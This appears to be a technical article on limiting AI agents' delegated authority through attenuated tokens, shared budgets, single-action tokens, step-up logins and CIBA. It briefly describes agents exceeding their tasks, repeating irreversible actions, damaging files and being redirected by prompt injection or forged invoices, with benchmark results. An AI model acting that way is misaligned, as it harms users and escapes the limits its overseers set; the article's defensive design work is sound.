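Public-key signatures remove the need to share a secret. Biscuit, an open token format, divides a token into signed blocks. Each block contains a public key for verifying the next one, and the token carries the private key that matches the last block's public key. A holder can use that private key to sign a further block of restrictions, then replace it with a new one. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify the token. Biscuit expresses its rules in a form of the logic language Datalog, so each service also needs software to evaluate them.

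*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar mechanism based on JWTs and authorization_details. The issuer signs a first token that lists the tools an agent may call, limits on their arguments and the agent's public key. To delegate, the invoice agent writes a second token with the same or narrower limits, an expiry no later than the first token's and the helper's public key, then signs it with its own private key. The helper signs each call with its key and presents the whole chain. The accounting service verifies every signature, confirms that no token is broader than its parent and checks the call against the last token. It needs only the first issuer's public key and makes no network request.

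The helper's token is sender-constrained, whereas a thief can use a copied macaroon if its caveats allow it. Niyikiza also limits the constraints to defined types, so that software can tell from their structure whether one is narrower than another. The design has no formal backing yet, though Niyikiza has asked the IETF's OAuth working group whether it considers the problem within its scope. Two closely related drafts appeared in August 2026. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) is intended to converge with Niyikiza's draft. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires every link in the delegation chain to narrow the scope and to keep or shorten the expiry.

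Offline narrowing can let an agent delegate access after its task has ended. OAuth's existing exchange method requires an agent to contact the authorization server at every delegation, so the server can refuse if the task is over. Niyikiza objects to this method because the contact slows the work and stops it if the server is unavailable. With offline narrowing, an invoice agent whose token lasts until 13:00 could create a helper token at 09:25, five minutes after the user accepted the work. The helper's token would be no broader than its parent, and the chain of signatures would not show that the task had ended. A macaroon with the tracker's caveat avoids this problem because every macaroon derived from it also contains the caveat.

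### Conditions the server does not understand

Suppose the accounting company adds the field "max_amount" to its ledger entries and updates the authorization server on Monday, but doesn't update one of its older ledger servers until Wednesday. On Tuesday the user approves entries of up to $500. The older server does not recognise the field, so it ignores the limit and posts an entry for $9,000. The signature is valid and no error appears, but the agent has more authority than the user approved.

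The existing rules make this mistake easy. Under the JWT standard, software must ignore claims it does not understand unless the application requires otherwise. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server to refuse unknown fields but set no such rule for resource servers. Cruz requires servers to enforce every constraint on an action, yet the draft's sample code checks for three constraints by name and ignores any others. Cruz also allows agents to present these tokens to servers that do not support the profile, but warns that those servers will not enforce its limits. During a changeover, a token may contain both a broad scope and narrow capabilities, and an older server will apply only the scope.

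A resource server should therefore refuse any request whose token contains a constraint it cannot evaluate. Macaroons work this way by design. The service lists the caveats it has found to be true for the request, and verification fails if the macaroon contains any other caveat that no discharge covers. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small authorization broker with similar tokens and confirmed that it refuses a malformed caveat. They tested their own code, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. A well-formed constraint with an unfamiliar name needs a separate test, because a parser can accept it.

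Refusal makes upgrades harder because the company has to update every ledger server before the authorization server starts using a new constraint. Any server that hasn't been updated will refuse the agent's requests.

Refusal also can't help when two services understand the same name differently. "max_amount": "500.00" could limit each entry or the whole task, and it could include or exclude tax. In Rich Authorization Requests, the object's type determines the meaning, but *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the standard provides no way to publish a description of a type, so developers have to agree on the meaning separately. Zehavi proposes descriptions that a client can look up automatically. These would help an agent form a correct request but would not make two companies use the same fields.

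Cruz defines common constraints for request counts, sizes, domains, regions and times, but none for an amount of money. Niyikiza proposes a public registry of constraint types. A shared type can limit a value to 500, but the meaning of an "amount" argument still depends on the tool.

### Permitted calls that do not serve the task

Cruz's "task" claim includes a purpose, and the draft requires a resource server to verify that each request is consistent with it. But under the detailed rules, the server must check only that the task's identifier and purpose are present and not empty. Comparing the meaning of the purpose with the requested action is optional, and the draft does not standardise a method. Cruz's example is a research task that tries to delete data, which a server could catch with a simple list of actions for each purpose. For privacy, Cruz also recommends a broad category such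 as "research" over a full description of the work, which leaves the server less to compare.

The invoice agent's right and wrong calls can use the same action. An attacker might slip a forged $480 invoice dated August 2026 into the company's records. The agent reads it and posts an entry while the task is active. The entry is its twelfth, the amount is below $500 and the purpose is still "invoice_reconciliation", so every condition in the token holds. The limits cap the total of such entries at $20,000, but they cannot identify a false one. To catch it, the accounting service would have to compare the invoice with the bank statement, which is the work the user gave the agent.

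## Limits on uses, spending and single actions

A signed token can state that the invoice agent may post 40 entries, but that number doesn't change as the agent posts them. If the accounting company runs two ledger servers and each keeps its own count, each will accept 40 entries, so the agent can post 80, worth up to $40,000. The limit works only if both servers share a counter.

The counter also has to be atomic, which means that no other request can intervene between reading the count and changing it. Suppose the agent has posted 39 entries and sends two more at once. If both servers read 39 before either writes 40, both accept. A database can prevent this by testing and changing the count in one operation:

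```
UPDATE budget
SET    entries = entries + 1,
       total   = total + 480.00
WHERE  task = 'recon-2026-q3'
  AND  entries < 40
  AND  total + 480.00 <= 20000.00
```

If the operation changes a row, the server may post the $480 entry. If it changes nothing, the server refuses.

The company could avoid sharing a counter by allotting 20 entries to each server. The agent could then never post more than 40, but a server that had used up its 20 would refuse entries while the other still had some left. (Vault can count the uses of its own tokens because programs present them to Vault itself.)

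### Crashes and retries

To enforce a budget, a server has to check it, deduct from it and carry out the action. If the server crashes partway through, the result depends on the order of the steps:

| Order | State after a crash between the steps | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| deduct, then post | one use gone, no entry | the agent can post only 39 entries |
| post, then deduct | entry posted, count unchanged | the agent can post a 41st entry |
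| both in one database transaction | both changes or neither | the count stays correct |

The accounting service can update its counter and ledger in a single transaction if both are in the same database. A gateway that counts calls to another company's service usually can't do this, so it should deduct each use before it forwards the call. The agent may then lose a use if the call fails, but it won't get extra uses.

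The record of the deduction has to survive a restart. *PACE* (2026), which describes an enforcement layer for agents' tool calls, considers a server that keeps its record of sent requests only in memory. If the server crashes after sending a request, the record is lost. After the restart, the recovery software treats the completed action as never sent and allows an automatic retry. *PACE* therefore requires a durable record. It also uses compare-and-swap, which changes a stored value only if it still matches the expected one, so that the server admits each token at most once, even across restarts.

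Even with a durable record, if the accounting service posts an entry but its reply gets lost, the agent cannot tell whether the entry exists. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to an action and repeats on every retry. A service that supports these keys stores the result of the action and returns it when the same key arrives again.

This remedy depends on the retry carrying the same key, which is less certain with an agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, reports a problem that Zheng and colleagues identified in their work on ACR-Fence. An agent restored from a saved checkpoint generates slightly different requests from before. The service treats these requests as new, so the agent can use spent authority again and repeat an irreversible action.

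### A fresh token for an old approval

Single-use tokens don't by themselves stop an agent from acting twice on one approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent requests another token, and the issuer, which records only that the first token has been used, creates one. The agent then sends another $500, for a total of $1,000 on one approval, although it has used each token only once.

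Their system, CapLease, keeps a durable record of the approval instead. The record covers the user, the exact action with its arguments and target, the confirmation and the number of permitted uses. An approval for one use goes through these steps:

1. When the agent requests authority, the ledger (here a database of approvals) looks for an existing record of the same action and confirmation. If it finds one, it returns that record without adding any uses.
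2. Before the action, the executor reserves the use with compare-and-swap and receives an idempotency key computed from the record, the use and the tool.
3. The executor calls the tool with this key.
4. The tool returns a receipt containing the key, and the ledger marks the use as complete.

If the receipt never arrives, the executor repeats step 3 with the same key. Revocation goes through the same ledger. Revoking before step 2 prevents the action from starting, but after that the reserved use can still go ahead.

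Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. Every run contained an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

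A control that recorded only which tokens had been used issued a new token for every repeated request. SUDP, an earlier system with single-use grants, blocked all duplicate uses of the same grant but allowed a fresh grant in all 282 workflows of a separate comparison. CapLease blocked both duplicate uses and fresh grants for repeated requests, as did a version that kept everything on the server and gave the executor only a reference to the record. This suggests that the protection comes from the stored state and that the token's form matters little.

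Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. They found no duplicate effects when the tool honoured the idempotency key, but duplicates did occur in a control test with a tool that ignored it. CapLease can therefore limit how many actions it admits, but the tool must honour the key to ensure that each one happens only once.

The ledger must also detect when two differently written requests are for the same action. An agent might write an amount as "480" in one request and "480.00" in the next. In a test of 648 pairs of calls, some equivalent and some with different effects, rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent pairs that were missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same. For the invoice agent, the rules would have to compare invoice numbers, because a supplier may send two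 genuine invoices for $480.

All this depends on accurate tool descriptions. When Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled actions with side effects as read-only, the system allowed unsafe execution in 9,302 of 9,584 cases.

### Sharing a budget with helpers

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a call budget with other limits. The system works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. A policy engine evaluates each proposed call and issues a short-lived signed token for each one it permits. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

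| Fields in an AgentCap token | Purpose |
|---|---|
| identifier, agent, session | tie the token to one agent in one session |
| action, resource, declared intent | specify the permitted call and its stated purpose |
| issue time, expiry | limit the token's age |
| initial call budget | sets the starting number of calls |
| prerequisites, forbidden combinations | relate the call to other permissions in the session |
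| trust score at issue, audit reference | record the basis for the decision |

The token contains only the initial budget. The gateway checks the remaining budget, the expiry, any revocation, the agent's identity and whether the call matches the permitted action and resource. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

AgentCap can also end access after suspicious behaviour. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each denied or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. Two such calls in a row reduce it to 0.392, and the agent loses permission to write. A third reduces it to 0.274, below the threshold of 0.3, and the agent loses all its permissions.

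An agent can delegate a token to a helper in the same session. The helper's token must cover the same action and resource, have no larger a budget than its parent, expire no later, and allow less further delegation. But these rules limit each token's budget separately, not the total across tokens. If the invoice agent has a budget of 40 and gives three helpers 40 each, every token satisfies the rules. If each token has its own counter, the helpers could post 120 entries in total and the invoice agent another 40.

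The gateway could prevent this by also counting each helper's call on the parent's counter. Or the system could reserve part of the parent's budget for a child when it creates the child, as Xu and colleagues do. The invoice agent might give each of three helpers 10 entries and keep 10 for itself. Each helper could then use its own counter, but the others couldn't use its leftover entries until the system returned them.

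Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, in which hostile text tries to redirect the agent:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
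| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

The figures come from one run of each condition, so they have no measure of variation. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and checking one took 79.9, so the added delay was negligible.

These results don't show that call budgets stop attacks, because AgentCap also checks whether sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source. In a smaller scenario, a system with only a lifetime and a call budget allowed eight calls before the budget ran out, whereas AgentCap completed the work and blocked all three malicious calls. The delegation tests covered attempts to escalate authority or reuse it in unrelated sessions, not several helpers overspending together.

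### When the cost is known only afterwards

A ledger entry has a known amount, so the accounting service can check it against the budget before posting. Some other actions use resources in amounts that become known only afterward. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a framework that limits several such resources together, including money, outside calls, computing time and model tokens. (Model tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are unrelated to access tokens.) As an example of what can go wrong, the paper cites a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

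A contract specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource budgets, duration, success criteria and termination conditions. While active, it ends in one of four terminal states:

- fulfilled, if the agent meets the success criteria within the limits
- violated, if it exhausts a resource budget
- expired, if the time runs out
- terminated, if someone cancels it

This is the "whichever comes first" rule with a recorded reason. However, the definition is inconsistent at the limit itself. An agent satisfies a budget if its consumption is no greater than the limit, but the contract is violated as soon as consumption equals the limit. The fortieth ledger entry would therefore be permitted and also violate the contract. Implementers have to choose whether reaching the limit counts as a violation.

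When an agent delegates work, Ye and Tan require the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. They keep 10–15% in reserve and return unused amounts to a shared pool. In 50 trials with three agents, the allocations never broke this rule. One agent still used 56,000 model tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor cannot interrupt a call to the model, and the call's full token use is known only when it finishes. A cap on the length of each reply would reduce the overshoot.

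In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. The agents used an average of 3,461 model tokens with a budget of 50,000 and at most three rounds, compared with 34,606 with no token limit and up to six rounds. The success rate was 52.9% with the budget and 60.0% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents with a budget also received prompts about how much of it remained, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the prompts or the number of rounds.

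On 50 logic puzzles, agents given 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents given 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. With the 30-second limit, 26% of runs timed out. In another test with 24 crisis-communication tasks, quality thresholds and limits on repetition cut model-token use by 23% without a significant change in quality.

Agent Contracts halt the agent between actions. They don't invalidate access tokens, so a copy of a token held by another program would keep working unless the monitor also requested revocation.

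### A payment token with a cap

The payments company Stripe offers a token that expires at a spending or time limit. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent collects the buyer's payment details and creates a shared payment token for a particular seller. The token refers to the buyer's payment method without revealing the card number. The agent sets a currency, an expiry and a maximum amount equal to the transaction total. It can revoke the token at any time.

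Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* gives four reasons for deactivation:

| Reason | Cause |
|---|---|
| consumed | the payments reached the maximum amount |
| expired | the token expired |
| resolved | a seller resolved the token |
| revoked | the issuer withdrew it |

The object also contains the amount captured so far. In Stripe's example, the token expires 24 hours after its creation. Stripe can enforce the spending limit relatively easily because it processes the payments and records the amount itself, so no outside service has to report how much the seller has charged.

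The cap protects a buyer against a seller who tries to charge more than agreed. It protects the buyer less against the agent, which chooses both the seller and the cap. An agent could also create tokens for ten sellers, each with a reasonable cap, and exceed what the buyer wanted to spend overall. To prevent that, a component outside the agent would have to keep a total across all the tokens.

### One token for one action

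An issuer can provide a separate token for each action instead of counting actions under one token. OAuth Transaction Tokens apply a similar idea inside a company's own systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines them. This draft from the IETF's OAuth working group was last revised on 30 July and has the group's consensus, but it is not yet a standard.

Suppose the invoice agent asks the accounting service to post an entry:

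1. The agent sends the request and its access token to the service's public endpoint.
2. The endpoint sends the access token and details of the request to an internal transaction token service.
3. That service returns a signed JWT containing the user's identity, the scope and selected details, such as the amount.
4. The endpoint passes the new token to the ledger program, which may pass it to other internal programs, such as one that calculates tax.

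Each program can verify that the call belongs to a genuine request and that nobody has altered the signed details. An attacker can no longer call these internal programs directly with only a stolen access token. But every call in the chain uses the same transaction token, so the token is not single-use.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues expect transaction tokens to last minutes or less. The token service must refuse to issue one if the access token has already expired, but it may issue one that outlasts the access token. If the agent sends a request at 12:59 and the transaction token lasts five minutes, internal programs could accept the token until 13:04, after the user's deadline. The draft leaves the token service to assess this risk.

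*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design for work that passes through several agents. Version 03, published in October, is an individual draft. It adds a claim called agentic_ctx, which records the agent that started the chain, the most recent agent and the number of agents so far, and can include the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. Before calling another program, an agent should exchange its transaction token for a replacement. The replacement keeps the same user, transaction identifier and audience, and its scope can only become narrower. The sample token lasts 300 seconds.

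Raut takes the replacement procedure from the base specification. The July draft of that specification has no separate section on replacement, but its security considerations cover the use of one transaction token to request another. Implementers should therefore check that the two drafts are still compatible.

The new claim has no field for a budget, a use count or the end of a task. Its agent count limits how far agents can pass work down a chain, but an agent can make any number of calls at the same position. A company could add its own budget field, but resource servers must ignore fields in this claim that they don't recognise, so an older server would let the agent exceed the budget. Raut requires software outside the language model to obtain the tokens and keep them out of the model's input and output, which makes it harder for hostile text to expose a token or skip the exchange.

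Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, proposes tying a token to one declared action. A root token sets the agent's maximum authority, and each delegated token must stay within it. The token for an individual action is sender-constrained and should last only seconds. It can include a digest, a short value computed from the declared action:

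```
{
  "tool": "ledger.post",
  "params": {
    "invoice": "INV-1043",
    "amount": "480.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "target": "ledger.example"
}
```

The accounting service recomputes the digest from the actual request and refuses the request if the digests differ, so an agent with this token cannot post $481 or use a different invoice. The issuer and the service must convert the action to text in exactly the same way before computing the digest. Coetzee ranks a mismatch in this conversion as the most likely serious flaw, because it could let an agent bypass the check completely.

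The service can verify the signatures and the digest offline, but it needs a record of used tokens to stop an agent from using one twice. If several servers accept the token, they have to share that record. The scheme also has the weakness that Xu and colleagues describe, because a fresh token for the same action would pass unless the issuer recognised the repeated approval. The digest would not catch a posting based on a forged invoice either, because the agent would declare the same posting that it then makes.

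### Losing track of the task

A leaked single-action token works for only one action and only for a few seconds. But no single-action token covers the invoice task as a whole. If the user allowed only 40 entries and the agent obtains 41 tokens for entries of $400 each, every token can still be valid. The service that issues the tokens needs a record of the task to detect the extra token.

Cancellation has the same problem. If the user cancels at 09:20, the latest single-action token expires within seconds, but the agent can get more as long as its access token or root token remains valid, just as it could with a refresh token.

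Some tasks also require several actions that belong together. To correct a ledger, an agent may need to reverse a wrong entry and then post the right one. If it receives a token only for the reversal, the ledger is left incomplete even though the agent used the token correctly. Asking the user to approve each action would not show them that the actions are related either, and they would have to make dozens of decisions instead of one.

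An issuer can link a task's tokens through a task record by checking the task's state and remaining budget before creating each token. One 2026 OAuth proposal calls such a record a Mission and allows a limit on the number of tokens issued from it. The same limit applies to the number of actions only if each token permits a single action and the service accepts each token only once.

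## Step-up authentication: requiring a fresh login during a task

Budgets and single-action tokens can limit an agent while the user is away. For a sensitive action, such as a large payment, a service may also require evidence that the user logged in recently or used a strong login method. In step-up authentication, a resource server demands such a login before it serves a request. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) standardised the messages for this demand.

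The resource server makes the demand because the authorization server often can't determine in advance when it will be needed. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shopping service that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain price. The service calculates the threshold using rules that the authorization server can't access.

### A payment above the threshold

Suppose the user also lets the invoice agent pay suppliers. For any payment above $1,000, the accounting service requires a login from the last five minutes with a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces a password. The user logged in with a password at 08:59, and the agent received token A at 09:00, valid until 10:00. At 09:12 it tries to pay an invoice:

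```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: ledger.example
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_A
Content-Type: application/json

{ "invoice": "INV-1051", "amount": "1200.00", "currency": "USD" }
```

Token A is valid and its scope includes payments, but the login behind it is 780 seconds old and used a password. The service refuses the payment and returns a challenge:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
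  error_description="A recent passkey login is required",
  acr_values="passkey",
  max_age="300"
```

The acr_values field lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference. "Acr" stands for "authentication context class reference", a label for how the user logged in. The max_age field gives the longest permitted time, in seconds, since the user last responded to a login prompt. A challenge can contain either field or both.

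The agent copies the two values into a new authorization request and opens it in the user's browser. This example omits the return address and other routine parameters:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=invoice-agent
  &scope=payments.create
  &acr_values=passkey
  &max_age=300 HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
```

The user logs in with a passkey at 09:13:00. The agent exchanges the resulting code for token B, which contains these claims among others:

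```
{
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "iat": 1790845985,
  "exp": 1790849585,
  "auth_time": 1790845980,
  "acr": "passkey"
}
```

At 09:13:10 the agent repeats the payment with token B. The service runs its usual checks, confirms that acr is "passkey" and subtracts auth_time from the current time. The login is 10 seconds old, so the payment goes through. The service can also get acr and auth_time through introspection.

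If the user cannot log in with a passkey, the authorization server should return the error "unmet_authentication_requirements" instead of a token. Otherwise the agent could keep collecting tokens that the accounting service rejects.

### One token, different answers

The same token can be good enough for one request and inadequate for another:

| Time | Token | Request | Age of login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
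| 09:12:00 | A | read an invoice | 780 s | accepted, no login rule applies |
| 09:12:00 | A | pay $1,200 | 780 s | refused |
| 09:13:10 | B | pay $1,200 | 10 s | accepted |
| 09:18:30 | B | pay $200 | 330 s | accepted, no login rule applies |
| 09:18:30 | B | pay $1,500 | 330 s | refused, though exp is 10:13:05 |

For large payments, token B therefore has an earlier ending than its exp:

```
end for large payments = min(exp, auth_time + max_age)
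                       = min(10:13:05, 09:18:00)
                       = 09:18:00
```

The agent can't extend this time limit with a refresh token. A renewed access token has a later exp but the same auth_time, because the user has not logged in again. The accounting service sets max_age when the request arrives, so it can shorten the limit to one minute during a suspected attack without replacing any tokens.

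Bertocci and Campbell note that an agent may do better to keep both tokens. If the stronger token has a short life, using it for routine calls would cause needless logins. The agent's software has to remember which token it obtained for which purpose, because an OAuth client must not read a token's contents to find out.

Login methods have no universal ranking. One company may rank a passkey above a password with a text-message code, while another accepts only the password and code. So the authorization server and the accounting service have to agree on what each acr value means.

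### What the login leaves open

Token B proves that the user logged in at 09:13, but not that the user approved a payment of $1,200, because the authorization request contains no amount or supplier. Unless another limit applies, the agent could use token B until 09:18 to pay $9,000 to somebody else.

The user may even have logged in for another purpose. Suppose they log in with the passkey at 09:30 to read a report, and the agent opens a new authorization request in the same browser two minutes later. That login already meets the five-minute limit, so an authorization server that remembers the earlier consent could issue another payment token without showing the user anything.

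A fresh login doesn't show that the task is still open. If the user logs in at 09:19 and accepts the work at 09:20, the login remains fresh enough for large payments until 09:24. It also doesn't revoke the older token. After the acceptance, token A still works until 10:00, and token B still works for small payments until 10:13:05. Access now outlasts the task by just over 53 minutes instead of 40, because the authorization server issued another one-hour token. Giving token B a shorter lifetime would avoid the increase.

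A refused login blocks the $1,200 payment, but the agent can still read invoices and post entries with token A. If the company wants the refusal to stop the task, its software has to revoke the grant as a separate step. An agent that never attempts a sensitive action also never receives a challenge, even long after its task has ended.

### Asking for more permission

"Step-up" can also mean a request for more scope. Under the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a server that receives a token with too little scope should return status 403 with the error "insufficient_scope" and the scopes the operation needs. A client acting for a user should then request a new token and retry no more than a few times.

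The client requests the new scopes along with all those it requested before. It therefore keeps the permissions it still needs, but the token's authority grows as the work proceeds. If the invoice agent started with permission to read invoices and post entries, its next token would allow both of those and payments. The server should list every missing scope in one challenge, so that a single action doesn't send the user through several consent screens.

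MCP's list of supporting standards does not include the one by Bertocci and Campbell, so an MCP server has no standard way to ask for a fresher login, as WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out. If a client treats a stale login as missing permission and asks for more scope, it gains authority, possibly while nobody is watching. WorkOS, which sells login software, recommends that a server send the user to a web page for approval and tie the approval to the user, the exact operation and a fresh login. MCP has a mechanism for opening such a page, but the server must check who opens it. Otherwise an attacker could start the request and trick someone else into completing it.

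Several proposals would let a service specify the permission it needs in more detail than a scope allows. Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto*, proposed that the service return a description of what the token lacks, such as a payment's amount and recipient. Their draft expired in January 2026. In May 2026, Lombardo explained on the OAuth mailing list that reviewers had struggled to define the range of possible challenges. The response body was also a poor place for the description, because protocols such as MCP already use it for their own messages, and the header has limited room. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Insufficient Claims Challenge*, proposes a simpler error that names the missing claims.

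Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, deal with the approval of a single operation. For the invoice agent, their draft would work like this:

1. The accounting service refuses the $1,200 payment and returns a signed challenge containing the amount, the supplier, a transaction identifier and a reason for asking.
2. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the program that handles logins for it.
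3. That program verifies the signature and sends the challenge to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server determines who has to approve. This may be the user, a manager or another owner of the data.
5. It shows the approver details from the signed challenge, without relying on the agent's own description.
6. After approval, it issues a short-lived token for this payment only. The token in their example lasts 120 seconds.
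7. The service checks that the transaction identifier and the payment details match. For a payment it should also accept the token only once.

This supplies the evidence of approval that a login lacks. It still doesn't tie the payment to the task, so a user who approves at 09:13 and cancels the whole task at 09:14 would have to rely on some other check to stop the payment. (An approval can also lapse before the agent acts on it.)

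| Mechanism | Error | What the new token has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertocci and Campbell | insufficient_user_authentication | a more recent or stronger login | proposed standard |
| Model Context Protocol | insufficient_scope | more scope | specification of July 2026 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | insufficient_authorization | missing details of the permission | individual draft, expired |
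| McGuinness | insufficient_claims | the claims that were missing | individual draft |
| Rosomakho and colleagues | transaction_authorization_required | approval of one operation | individual draft |

All five mechanisms add something to what the agent can do. None of them takes away a permission it already has.

### Reaching a user who has left

The browser login assumes that the user is at the computer. Suppose the user left for a meeting at 09:10 with only a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, defined a way to move the login to another device. The flow, usually called CIBA, begins with a direct request from the agent's software to the authorization server:

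```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid+payments.create
&login_hint=user-5ba552
&acr_values=passkey
&binding_message=PAY-1051
&requested_expiry=300
```

The agent's software also has to prove its own identity. The login hint tells the authorization server whom to contact. The server replies immediately with an identifier for the request, the request's lifetime and usually a minimum interval between status checks:

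```
{
  "auth_req_id": "1c266114-a1be-4252-8ad1-04986c5b9ac1",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "interval": 5
}
```

The server then prompts the user's phone. The user has to log in and decide whether to grant the request. The agent's software learns the result in one of three ways, which the company chooses when it registers the agent. In poll mode, the software polls the server repeatedly and receives "authorization_pending" until there is an answer. In ping mode, the server notifies the software that a result is ready to collect. In push mode, the server delivers the tokens directly.

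CIBA therefore collects a decision as well as a login, but the user sees little of what the decision is about. The binding message should be short and let the user match the prompt on the phone with a message on the device that started the request, which a user in a meeting can't see. The agent's side also writes the binding message, so a compromised agent could label a fraudulent payment "PAY-1051". Rosomakho and colleagues avoid this weakness by taking the details from the service's signed challenge.

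The two standards don't work together automatically. A CIBA request has a field for acr_values but no standard field for max_age. Fernandez and colleagues place acr in the ID token, which describes the login to the agent's software, but the accounting service reads the access token. A company that answers a step-up challenge through CIBA has to make sure its authorization server also writes acr and auth_time into the access token.

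While it waits, the agent can use token A to continue any work that doesn't depend on the payment. Its software should save the payment's exact details and an idempotency key in case it restarts. When the new token arrives, the software should check again that the task is active and the invoice still unpaid.

The request's lifetime has to be a compromise. Suppose the agent requests a payment at 09:12. If the request lasts 300 seconds, the prompt expires at about 09:17, and a user who looks at the phone at 09:40 has nothing to approve. If it lasts four hours, the user could still approve the payment at 12:50. The prompt might still be on the phone even if the user had cancelled the task in between, because CIBA doesn't connect the request to a task.

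### Challenges that stall the work

An agent with several helpers can receive many login challenges at once. If three helpers each try to make a payment above $1,000 at the same time and each starts its own login, the user receives three nearly identical prompts. A coordinator could instead hold the payments, ask for one login that meets the strictest requirement, and obtain the tokens while that login is fresh.

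The value of max_age determines how often the user must log in again. Suppose the agent makes 12 large payments, two minutes apart, starting just after a login. With a limit of five minutes, each login covers three payments, so the user logs in four times over 22 minutes. With a limit of one minute, the user logs in 12 times. The agent could prepare all the payments first and send them together after a single login, but that login would not show that the user had looked at any of them.

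A limit can also be too short to meet. Bertocci and Campbell's sample challenge has a max_age of five seconds. If the code exchange and the repeated request together take six seconds, the new token is too old when it arrives, and the service sends another challenge. A CIBA client that polls every five seconds could use up all five between two polls, and a resource server whose clock runs ten seconds fast would refuse every such token. The limit therefore has to exceed the time the whole exchange takes plus any clock difference, and the agent should stop retrying after a few attempts.

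Some agents have no way to start the login. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report about the coding tool Cursor, describes a user whose agent needed an extra scope. Cursor offered no way to grant it during the session, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. The report is about scope, but a login challenge would also fail in a program that doesn't pass challenges on to the user.

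*OAuth 2.0 for First-Party Applications* (Parecki, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines an endpoint that often lets an app log the user in without a browser. The app still falls back to the browser in high-risk cases, where a step-up challenge is most likely. Giving the agent the user's password or passkey would let it complete the login itself, but then the login would no longer show that a person was present.

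When an agent acts with no user involved, nobody can answer a login challenge. In the May 2026 mailing-list exchange, Kahrer introduced a draft for such cases. It lets the authorization server request more information from the agent's software before issuing a token. For instance, if the grant is broader than the current task, the server can check that the agent still has a mandate. The information would still have to come from a source that the server trusts more than it trusts the agent.

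Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious resource server could also send challenges simply to make users log in. CIBA can optionally guard against unwanted prompts with a secret code that the user must give the client before each request. The client must not store the code, so this defence doesn't suit an agent whose user is away.

### Users who approve by habit

Frequent prompts may train people to approve them without reading. Recent studies have examined approval prompts for agents, but not step-up logins. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to approve each action still allowed about 40% of those seven.

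This figure doesn't measure fatigue alone, because some participants may have judged an extra action useful, and no real money or data was at stake. It still shows that human approval is weak evidence that an action belongs to the task.

Yan also tested standing rules. Participants in another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Its participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran.

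*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

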